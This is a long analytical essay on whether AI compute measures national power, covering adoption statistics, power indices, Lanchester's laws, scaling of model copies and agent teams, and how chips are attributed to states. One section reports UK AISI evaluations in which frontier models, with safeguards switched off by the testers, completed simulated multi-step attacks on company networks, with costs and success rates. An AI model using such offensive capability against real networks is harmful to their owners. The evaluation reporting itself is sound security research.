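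The world's AI computing capacity more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the flat 37 percent is evidence that extra compute does not quickly become extra strength, though weaker evidence than it looks. The survey counts companies that report any effect, so it would miss a large gain at a company that had already reported a small one. Competition can also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, so that the economy gains while profits stay flat.

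China publishes no figure that matches the Census Bureau's. In July 2026, an industry ministry official said the "penetration rate" of AI among major large and medium-sized enterprises was more than 30 percent, according to Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper. The nearest American figure covers establishments with more than 250 employees, over half of which expect to use AI within six months. If the two governments define AI use in roughly the same way, larger American firms are ahead.

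Figures for individuals differ even more. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports an official count of 602 million users in December 2025, more than 42 percent of the population. A month earlier, Microsoft had estimated that only 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares Microsoft's estimate with two older surveys of organisations. One put China well ahead in the use of generative AI, by 83 percent to 65 percent, and the other had Greater China and North America almost level.

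Counting tokens avoids having to define who counts as a user. China's statistics bureau reported that the country used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up more than 40 percent since the end of 2025 (TechNode, *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March*, 2026). That shows rapid growth in use, but a token that helps a factory cut waste counts the same as one in an idle chat. The use of AI inside factories is growing more slowly. *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications* (Zhu, 2026) reports that manufacturing's share of Chinese AI applications rose from 19.9 percent in 2024 to 25.9 percent in 2025, still well below the share in research and marketing.

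None of this shows that China is adopting AI faster than the United States. If the United States leads in both compute and adoption, American success in the next few years would fit either theory.

### The industries outside the data centre

The research firm Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) criticizes American policymakers for concentrating on chips, cloud computing and models, the parts of the AI industry where the United States and its partners look strongest. It divides the industry into eight layers and uses market shares to score each from 0 to 4. The "other G7+" column covers the remaining G7 countries, the rest of the European Union and partners such as Taiwan and South Korea.

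| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (telecoms networks and cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices, including drones and robots | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

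The United States averages 2.1 and China 1.4 on semiconductors, cloud and models, but China leads by 1.74 to 1.31 across all eight layers. Adding the allies' scores raises the American side's average to 2.15, which is why Goujon and colleagues conclude that only a coalition can match China's scale. These averages weight every layer equally, which is no easier to defend here than in CINC, since a drone maker can usually find another supplier of office software but cannot make motors without magnets.

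A shortage in a small industry can hold up a very large one. Data centres need a lot of optical fibre, whose cores contain germanium, and China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium. China also refines nearly all of the rare earths used in the magnets that drive robots, drones and electric cars. A rival could open new mines, but a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open on average.

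China, in turn, depends on foreign chips. Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2030 it will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. Chinese chips need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computation, so with them the same electricity would support the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts, which is still enough to match American computing power. China's problem is making the chips. Taiwan's TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for its most advanced chips as the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC have for their best chips, which are of an older generation. The report therefore supports counting other resources alongside compute.

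Beijing has responded to the shortage by emphasising the use of AI. Its "AI+" plan aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though the targets are too vague to check. The strategy relies on cheap open-weight models and on exporting the devices that run them. If enough countries refused to connect Chinese equipment to their networks, China's factories could have too few customers.

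A compute index also leaves out the industries that supply a long war. AI agents can improve the design of a warship, but a state still needs a shipyard to build it. Chinese yards build about half of the world's merchant tonnage, and American yards build well under 1 percent. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American factories were making about 14,000 artillery shells a month in the main calibre, 155 millimetres. The army then spent billions of dollars on expansion, but output took more than two years to reach about 40,000 a month. Shortages of machinery, explosives and trained workers caused the delays, and more data centres would not have supplied these.

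CINC covers some of this capacity through steel and energy, but it does not count robots, which can substitute for factory workers as running copies of an AI substitute for office workers. According to CSIS, China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, about five times the United States' 393,700. China also installed 54 percent of the world's new factory robots that year, according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* in the newsletter CIW.

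### Compute as a seventh component of CINC

The obvious compromise is to keep the old index and add compute to it. If C is a state's CINC score and k its share of the world's AI computing power, the new score is

$$C' = \frac{6C + k}{7} = C + \frac{k - C}{7}$$

The score moves by one-seventh of the difference between the state's share of compute and its old score, which is very little for most states. All countries outside the United States and China together have about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, so even if one of them had all of it, the new term would contribute only 0.014 to its score. If China lost two-thirds of its 15 percent share, which would be a disaster on the compute view, its score would also fall by only 0.014. A state that owned every AI chip in the world and nothing else would score 0.143, less than the 0.171 that China would score with its 2007 CINC score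 and no chips.

The exception is the United States, because its share of compute, about 75 percent, is so far above its share of everything else.

| Index | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| CINC, 2007 | 0.142 | 0.199 |
| With compute as a seventh component | 0.229 | 0.192 |
| With compute and robot installations | 0.213 | 0.236 |

Adding compute puts the United States first, and then adding robots puts China first again. The last row assumes that the American share of new robots is about a fifth of China's, as it is for robots already in operation. The table also combines 2007 scores with recent figures for compute and robots, and China's share of world steel output has since grown from over a third to more than half. A 60-point lead in compute can overturn a CINC gap of up to 10 points, so if China's lead on the six older components is now wider than that, adding compute would not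 change the order.

The larger flaw is that the formula adds the components together, so a state could make up for having no steel with a bigger share of chips, or for having no chips with a bigger army. Under the conversion argument, a state needs these resources together, just as it needs both chips and electricity in the formula for gross domestic intelligence, which takes the smaller of the two. An index built on that principle would penalise the United States for its weakness in shipbuilding and China for its weakness in chips, but its author would have to decide how many chips go with how many tonnes of steel, and nobody has the data for that.

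### Whether AI will shorten the delay

Defenders of compute as a measure can reply that running copies of AI agents can do much of the work of conversion. OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, list states' ability to understand and adapt to their surroundings among the things AI will change. If AI agents rewrite a ministry's old software, train its staff and redesign its procedures, the state with the most agents may also become the fastest adopter.

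Some of this has started. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because coding agents could build it. Among large companies, the share using agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Lichtenberg reports that American adoption is 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it, so cheaper compute would directly speed up adoption at those companies.

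AI can also speed up the design of weapons and machines. Daniels and Chang noted in 2021 that Google had used a machine-learning system to lay out its next AI chips, and that laboratories were beginning to automate experiments. New designs must still be tested and produced, so the time saved depends on how much of the total time design took.

Suppose that a state has seven times its rival's compute but needs six years to put new chips to use, while the rival needs four. Under the formula for delay, the two-year difference reduces the state's advantage from 7 to about 1.1. If AI halves both delays, the difference shrinks to one year and the advantage rises to 2.8. Help that reaches both sides equally would therefore still favour the side with more chips, as long as it shortens long delays by more years than short ones.

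This will probably take longest in mines, trials and shell factories. Kapoor and colleagues see a second limit in the widening gap between tasks where a computer can check success, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Reorganising a ministry or an army is also open-ended, since nobody can check the result for years. The delay is therefore likely to shrink first in software, hacking and chip design. For the rest of the economy, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) expect AI to separate strong states from weak ones, but perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim, in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a report for the think tank RAND.

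### Observations that would favour each side

The conversion view would be best supported if states with little compute but fast adoption gained ground on states with plenty of compute but slow adoption. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal notes that middle powers such as Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. Japan and South Korea have strong manufacturers, while the Gulf states can afford large data centres but have much less industry to use them. If productivity and arms production grew faster in Japan and South Korea than in the Gulf states, despite a smaller share of compute, that would count against measuring strength by the number of chips alone. Researchers would have to decide in advance whether a state's total includes chips that a foreign company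 owns.

If the share of companies reporting a profit from AI stays near 37 percent through several more years of rapid growth in compute, the bottleneck is probably in the companies. If the share instead rises sharply soon after each new generation of models, without companies reorganising much, that would suggest that better and more plentiful AI was enough.

The best evidence for the compute view would be a shrinking delay between a model's release and its routine use in factories and armed forces, especially if the delay shrank fastest in the states with the most chips. For example, if a compute-rich state could double its output of shells or drones in six months, when a similar expansion took more than two years after 2022, compute would have begun to supply some of the industrial strength that the older indices measured by steel production.

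## Whether more copies can beat a better model

The compute view and the efficiency view lead to opposite forecasts when one side has more running copies and the other has a better model. Military theorists have studied an older version of this problem, in which a large army fights a smaller one with better soldiers. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently wrote equations for it. In these equations, the winner depends on how many fighters can attack the same opponent at once.

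### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose that two armies have A and B fighters, and that each fighter puts opponents out of action at a rate of α on A's side and β on B's. With long-range weapons, every fighter can aim at any opponent, so each army shrinks at a rate set by the number of enemies still shooting:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, so A wins if αA² is greater than βB². This result is called the square law, and army size is squared in it because a larger army does more damage and also has more fighters to absorb the damage it takes.

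When soldiers with spears meet in a narrow pass, only equal numbers can fight at any moment, and the rest of the larger army has to wait. In that case A wins if αA is greater than βB, which is the linear law.

If 2,000 fighters meet 1,000 of equal quality, the larger army wins with 1,000 survivors under the linear law and 1,732 under the square law. To draw, the smaller army needs fighters twice as good under the linear law and four times as good under the square law. Real battles fall between the two, so analysts sometimes use an exponent of 1.5, which would require fighters 2.8 times as good.

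The larger army loses part of its advantage if it cannot bring everyone to the fight at once. Suppose that the 1,000 are twice as good as their opponents, and that the 2,000 arrive in two groups of 1,000, one after the other. Under the square law, the 1,000 beat the first group with 707 survivors, who then draw with the second. Double the quality is therefore enough for a draw, as it is under the linear law.

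A contest between AI systems would resemble the square law if each side's copies were trying to disable the machines that run the other side's copies, because any copy could attack any target and each machine lost would weaken that side's counterattack. Operators can restart a lost copy elsewhere from the saved weights, so the losses that matter would be chips and network access. The linear law is a better fit when each copy deals with one opponent, as in thousands of separate negotiations, or when copies divide up a search and their results add together.

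Quality-adjusted compute in effect assumes the linear law. In the earlier example, state B had half of state A's 10 million H100-equivalents but a six-month lead worth a factor of 2.45. If that lead lets B run 2.45 times as many copies per chip of a model as good as A's, B has more copies and wins under either law. If it instead makes each copy 2.45 times as effective, B wins under the linear law by 12.2 to 10 but loses under the square law by 61 to 100. An index would therefore have to distinguish a lead that lets a state run more copies from one that makes each copy more effective.

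Both laws also assume that a weak fighter can sometimes hurt a strong one. If it never can, a force of weak fighters cannot win, however large it is.

### Compute and winning odds in board games

The most direct measurements of how compute affects a contest come from board games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect their own two sides of the board. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, which combines self-play with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. Jones varied the board size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, along with the network size and the length of training, and saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training. Each matched pair of versions played 1,024 games, for a total of about 700 million.

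Between random play and perfect play, ten times the training compute raised a player's rating by about 500 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The odds of winning equal 10 to the power of the rating difference divided by 400. Doubling the training compute adds about 150 points, which gives a player a 70 percent chance of winning against one trained with half as much. Jones rounds this to two in three.

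Jones compares the result with a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player's chance of winning is then its share of all the draws:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}$$

This is the same formula as the capability ratio. Carroll and Kenkel calculated that ratio from CINC scores and found that it predicted barely better than guessing. The formula predicts Hex results fairly well, probably because both players use the same method, commit all their compute to the game and cannot refuse to play.

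The two-in-three rule concerns training compute, which produces a better player. Jones also measured the value of compute spent during play by varying the size of the search at each move from 1 to 512 positions. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the playing-time compute. Together, the two figures imply that a player with twice the search wins about 68 percent of games against an otherwise identical opponent, almost as many as a player with twice the training. Within this range, a worse network that searches further can beat a better one.

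Jones had expected compute used during play to be much cheaper than compute used in training. The paper suggests that it can replace training so easily because a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. But a player trains once and searches in every game, so a side that expects many contests has more reason to invest in training.

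The exchange also has limits. As the search grows, any one network's strength rises along an S-shaped curve that levels off. Players trained with less than a minimum amount of compute did no better than random, and that minimum quadrupled with each step in board size. Once play is perfect, more compute cannot improve it. Elo ratings are uninformative in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, and real conflicts between states may be partly like this.

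Hex has unusually simple rules, and Jones wanted to know whether the pattern would hold in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Like Hex, these are board games with fixed rules and a definite winner, and most of the work that states would give to language models has neither.

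### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use extra copies of a language model is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. Running it 300 times can therefore match a single attempt by a model that succeeds 95 percent of the time, provided somebody can pick out the right answer.

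Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts help a model fix a set of real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts at each fault, it produced at least one working repair for 56 percent. Many copies of this weaker model therefore beat one run of the best system of the time, which fixed 43 percent.

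Software repairs are easy to check, because an automatic test can reject a bad one within minutes. Mathematical proofs written for a computer to verify have the same advantage. Where Brown and colleagues had no such check, they chose among the answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them, and the results stopped improving after several hundred attempts. A general staff with 250 plans for a campaign is in a worse position, since it can try only one.

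Voting among identical copies works badly because they tend to make the same mistakes. They have the same weights, so they share any gaps in knowledge or mistaken beliefs from training. An operator can add variety by changing the instructions or making the model's word choice more random, but neither supplies knowledge that the model lacks.

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and 101 copies of it vote on each question. If every copy has an independent 60 percent chance of being right on each question, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If every copy instead gets the same 40 percent of questions wrong, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, however many copies vote.

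For numerical estimates, such as the size of a rival's fuel reserves, statisticians can calculate how many independent estimates a group of similar ones is worth. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 independent estimates, and no number of copies is ever worth more than ten. This is a reason to count distinct models as well as copies, as Clancy and Naugle propose, since models with different training should share fewer errors.

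An opponent can also exploit errors that the copies share. A forged document that deceives one copy will probably deceive most of the others, while a human staff of the same size might include somebody who notices the forgery.

### Teams that divide the work

Copies can also split a task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their results. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked it. Decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents. Every team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less.

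| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many software tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Step-by-step planning | 57% | −39% | −70% |

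The changes are relative to the single agent's rate. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at the company's operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where a player has to look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the object, in that order. Teams gave these steps to different agents, who repeated work that a single agent did quickly and used much of their budget for messages to each other.

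On the financial tasks, teams of weaker models did better than stronger models working alone. Alone, Google's models succeeded 28 percent of the time and OpenAI's 46.5 percent. In centralised teams, Google's models reached 74 percent, but OpenAI's reached 79 percent. A better way of organising copies is easy to imitate, and once both sides use it, the difference in model quality remains.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The agents had less room to improve but still had to coordinate. Independent teams wasted the most work on one agent's uncaught errors, about four times as much as centralised teams by one estimate. Their task failure rates differed much less.

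These results probably understate how much extra copies would help a side with more chips. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among up to four agents, whereas a state with more chips could give each agent a full budget. In their statistical analysis, using a more capable AI model clearly improved performance, but the number of agents had no clear effect of its own. The analysis explains only a little over a third of the variation in results.

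*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents working together to build software applications. On these tasks, tokens used per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose, as coordination took up more of the work. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The study measured token use, so a larger team might still finish sooner or produce better software.

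These limits apply to a single project. A state with 100 million copies could run 12.5 million teams of eight, and its total output would keep growing with the number of chips as long as it had enough separate projects worth doing. Additional copies help least when the outcome depends on one project whose steps must be done in sequence.

### Larger budgets for a single agent

An operator with spare chips can also let one agent work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much this helps in simulated attacks on computer networks. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted an attack of 32 steps and another of seven. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no plateau in the range tested.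 Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent.

On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, so doubling the tokens would bring a gain of at most 18 percent. An operator with twice as many chips as a rival therefore gets much less advantage if it uses them for one long attempt than for separate tasks that each add to the total.

Other kinds of work show similar gains. AISI found that performance on software tasks improved by about 25 percent when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The Decoder reports a gain of around 22 percent on difficult academic questions. About 8 percent of AISI's shorter security tasks required budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so an owner with a smaller budget would have judged them beyond the model's ability.

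A larger budget may not make up for a worse model, because some models gain more from it than others. AISI found that newer models kept improving at high budgets while older ones gained less. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, an essay on Blake Crosley's blog, reviews the institute's reports from April to July 2026. According to the essay, the strongest models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while weaker ones, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, had stalled.

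Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old model completes 6 steps of an attack on 10 million tokens and 2 more for every tenfold increase. A new model completes 10 steps on the same budget and 6 more for every tenfold increase. At 100 million tokens, the new model completes 16 steps and the old one 8. The old model would need a trillion tokens, 10,000 times as many, to reach 16. If both sides get more compute, the gap widens, and the side with the old model would need an enormous advantage in chips to close it.

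### A threshold between two similar models

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The costs and times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

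| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. These conditions make the test a poor guide to how any of the models would do against a defended company, but they are less of a problem for comparing the models with each other.

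The difference was hard to predict from general measures of quality. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on an index of general ability, and that GPT-6 Astra was only two points ahead on an index for programming. The models came out about two months apart, which is worth a factor of 1.35 if efficiency improves sixfold per year. A quality-adjusted index would therefore have rated a side with Sol and twice the chips as the stronger one.

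Tests closer to the task did show a difference, though a smaller one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from security challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category.

Over a long chain of steps, a moderate difference like this can separate a model that usually succeeds from one that almost never does. Suppose a task has 32 steps and an attempt fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 72 percent of its attempts. A model that is right 90 percent of the time completes 3.4 percent, and one that is right 80 percent of the time completes fewer than one in a thousand. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, the 90 percent model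 needs 86 attempts and the 80 percent model needs about 3,800.

Enough copies may therefore be able to pass what looks like a threshold. If an operator can check every step and repeat only the failures, the model with 80 percent reliability needs an average of just 40 tries at single steps. Repetition would also help Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 became the first model to finish an easier AISI network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. At that rate, nine attempts would give a 96 percent chance of at least one success.

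It is hard to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with more attempts or tokens. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's own caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If Sol had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, it would fail all of them about one time in twenty even with a true success rate of 22 percent. At a rate of 5 percent, 60 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's median run, the total would be about $26,000, a small sum for a government. But if Sol kept failing at the same point because it lacked the same idea, 60 attempts would be no better than 12.

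The token data are ambiguous for a model as new as Sol. Older models stop improving, but Sol came out in July 2026, after all seven models in the institute's study of budgets, and AISI expects recent models in particular to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. The way testers set up a model can matter as much as its budget. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), changing two settings tripled Sol's score on a set of puzzle games. The changes let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress its record of past work. The institute could learn much more by testing Sol on the same network with ten times the budget and several different setups.

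Once a model is past the threshold, even a small stock of chips can support many runs. At $168 a run, a million dollars would buy almost 6,000. If only one side has such a model, that side can be far stronger in this field with a fraction of its rival's compute. If both have one, the number of chips matters again because it limits how many networks each can work on at once.

### Which contests favour numbers

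The number of copies each side runs should be a good predictor of which side wins when the work consists of many separate tasks, success is easy to check, and both sides' models can do the tasks at least occasionally. A race to find flaws in the same widely used software comes close to meeting these conditions, as does a search through millions of candidate materials in simulation or for a proof that a computer can verify. In such races, a side with twice as many copies of an equally good model should finish first about two times in three, as in the toy model of Hex. A rival with half as many copies would need about twice the success rate per attempt to have an even chance.

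Numbers should matter even more in a contest of attrition, where copies can concentrate on any target and each loss weakens a side's ability to strike back. Under Lanchester's square law, a side's strength in such a contest grows with the square of its numbers, but that exponent is only a guess for AI systems because no one has measured how they fare in one.

The better model should win when success depends on one long series of decisions and nobody can check them until it is too late to try again. A government in a diplomatic crisis can ask a million copies for advice but can send only one reply. If the copies misread the rival's intentions, they will probably all make the same mistake. The same applies to choosing a war plan or designing a single large weapons programme, although copies can still help with the parts that simulations can test.

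Contests are hardest to forecast when the task is near the limit of what current models can do. The number of copies is then little help in predicting the winner until someone has tested both sides' models on the task itself, and a test from two months earlier may already be out of date.

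## Which compute counts as a state's own

To compare how many copies two states can run, an analyst has to decide which chips belong to which state. Suppose that an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. An analyst could assign those chips in four ways:

- By location, they belong to Malaysia, where the building stands.
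- By ownership, they belong to the United States, where the cloud company has its headquarters.
- By use, they belong to China, because a Chinese developer decides what they run.
- By legal command, they belong to whichever government can lawfully direct or stop their work. Malaysia and the United States both have a claim, since Malaysian police can enter the building and American law binds the owner.

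The older indices had less trouble deciding what counts as a state's own. A steelworks can also have a foreign owner, but its steel has to travel by rail or ship before a foreign army can use it, whereas a chip's output reaches a user on another continent in a fraction of a second.

### Counts by location

For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (November 2026), Xie, Bistline and colleagues compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from public documents. They found direct evidence of AI hardware or purpose-built AI facilities at 181 sites. They then used a statistical model to identify other sites with similar power supplies, cooling and equipment density, and gave doubtful cases partial weight. The AI-oriented sites they identified had 13.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, including 9.2 gigawatts (67 percent) in the United States.

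Published expansion plans would raise the world total to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73 percent in the United States, 5 percent in China and 3 percent in the United Kingdom. The Chinese figure, 2.5 gigawatts, is almost certainly too low. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's total, so the total is about 2 million. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of server and network power, so 2 million of them would need 2.9 gigawatts. China therefore seems to have had more AI hardware in 2025 than its published plans imply for 2030.

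Xie and colleagues say they left sites unresolved when they found no public evidence of AI there, rather than classing them as sites without AI. Their figure of 67 percent is the American share of the capacity they could identify, and it overstates the actual American share if Chinese operators disclose less than American ones.

Customs records avoid some of this problem, because companies in Taiwan package and export nearly all advanced AI chips. Epoch AI used these records and estimates of Chinese production to estimate each country's share of the computing power shipped since 2022, with 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The report adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but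 many of them are weaker models. Counting chips without adjusting for their performance would nearly double China's share.

These shares can go out of date quickly. Quarterly additions to the world's stock have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock itself grows at that rate, the chips in place at the end of 2024 will make up about 16 percent of it at the end of 2026.

Third place is much less certain than the first two. In the inventory by Xie and colleagues, the United States, China and South Korea together used 45.5 of the 57.2 terawatt-hours of electricity that AI data centres consumed in 2024. Yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues list South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Both can be right if South Korea's capacity is spread over many mixed-use sites, which the inventory includes but a list of large clusters would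 miss. Published plans would put the United Kingdom third by 2030.

### Counts by ownership

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents data on which companies own AI chips. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The full American share must be higher, because the "Other" category, which holds a significant minority of chips, includes smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave. If Chinese companies own all the chips on Chinese soil, China's 2 million H100-equivalents would be about a tenth of the world's roughly 21 million. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than twice as much as China.

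| Rule | Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Identified power capacity, 2024 | 67% | | |
| Location | Known AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | EU under 5% |
| Location | Computing power shipped since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | |
| Location | Planned power capacity, 2030 | 73% | 5% | UK 3% |
| Ownership | Computing power, end of 2025 | over 71% | about 10% | |

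The American share of computing power is similar whether counted by location or by ownership, but the two counts do not cover the same chips. On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, as Clancy and Naugle recount. The damaged machines were American by ownership, but their location had put them within range of Iranian drones, and the outages were in the region.

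Few governments own much AI hardware. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for investments that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and Epoch AI reports that these made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. But companies seem to own most of the chips bought this way, so even the leading powers would score very low on an index of state-owned compute.

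### Counts by use

Cloud companies own almost all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic was using more than 1 million. Together they were using nearly 3 million, more than China's entire stock.

It isn't always clear who the user is. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, using a stock of chips that may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's. Those chips could be counted as OpenAI's because OpenAI historically received 20 percent of the revenue, but OpenAI may not be able to move them to other work, such as research. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounts. Anthropic pays for the capacity that cloud companies use to sell its models and records all the revenue as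 its own, so Epoch AI includes that capacity in Anthropic's total. OpenAI did neither, so Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's chips out of OpenAI's total. Whether to include such capacity can change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent.

Revenue is a poor test of whose strength a chip adds to. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract, and OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from the models Microsoft hosts. A count based on revenue would have reduced OpenAI's total by up to about 435,000 H100-equivalents, even though the same chips were running the same models for the same customers.

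Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American cloud infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread. For a measure of latent power, though, who can reassign a chip on short notice is a better test of whose compute it is than the origin of the model it runs. When a chip in an American cloud runs Kimi for an American customer, neither Kimi's developer, Moonshot, nor the Chinese government can reassign it, so by this test it does not count as Chinese.

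By this test, a chip that a Chinese developer rents abroad counts as Chinese for as long as the lease lasts. Cloud companies do not publish their customers' nationalities, so nobody outside them can say how much computing power Chinese firms rent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the widely cited shares of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, warns that a system's location does not show who uses it.

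### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

American export controls were based first on location, then on ownership and then on use. The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips going to China. Since 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply such chips to customers in other countries whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restated this requirement in guidance dated 31 May (BIS 2026). The guidance followed questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia (Quartz 2026).

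Neither requirement stopped Chinese companies from renting chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that American rules generally permitted Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, with restrictions on certain uses and customers. This let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips that they could not import.

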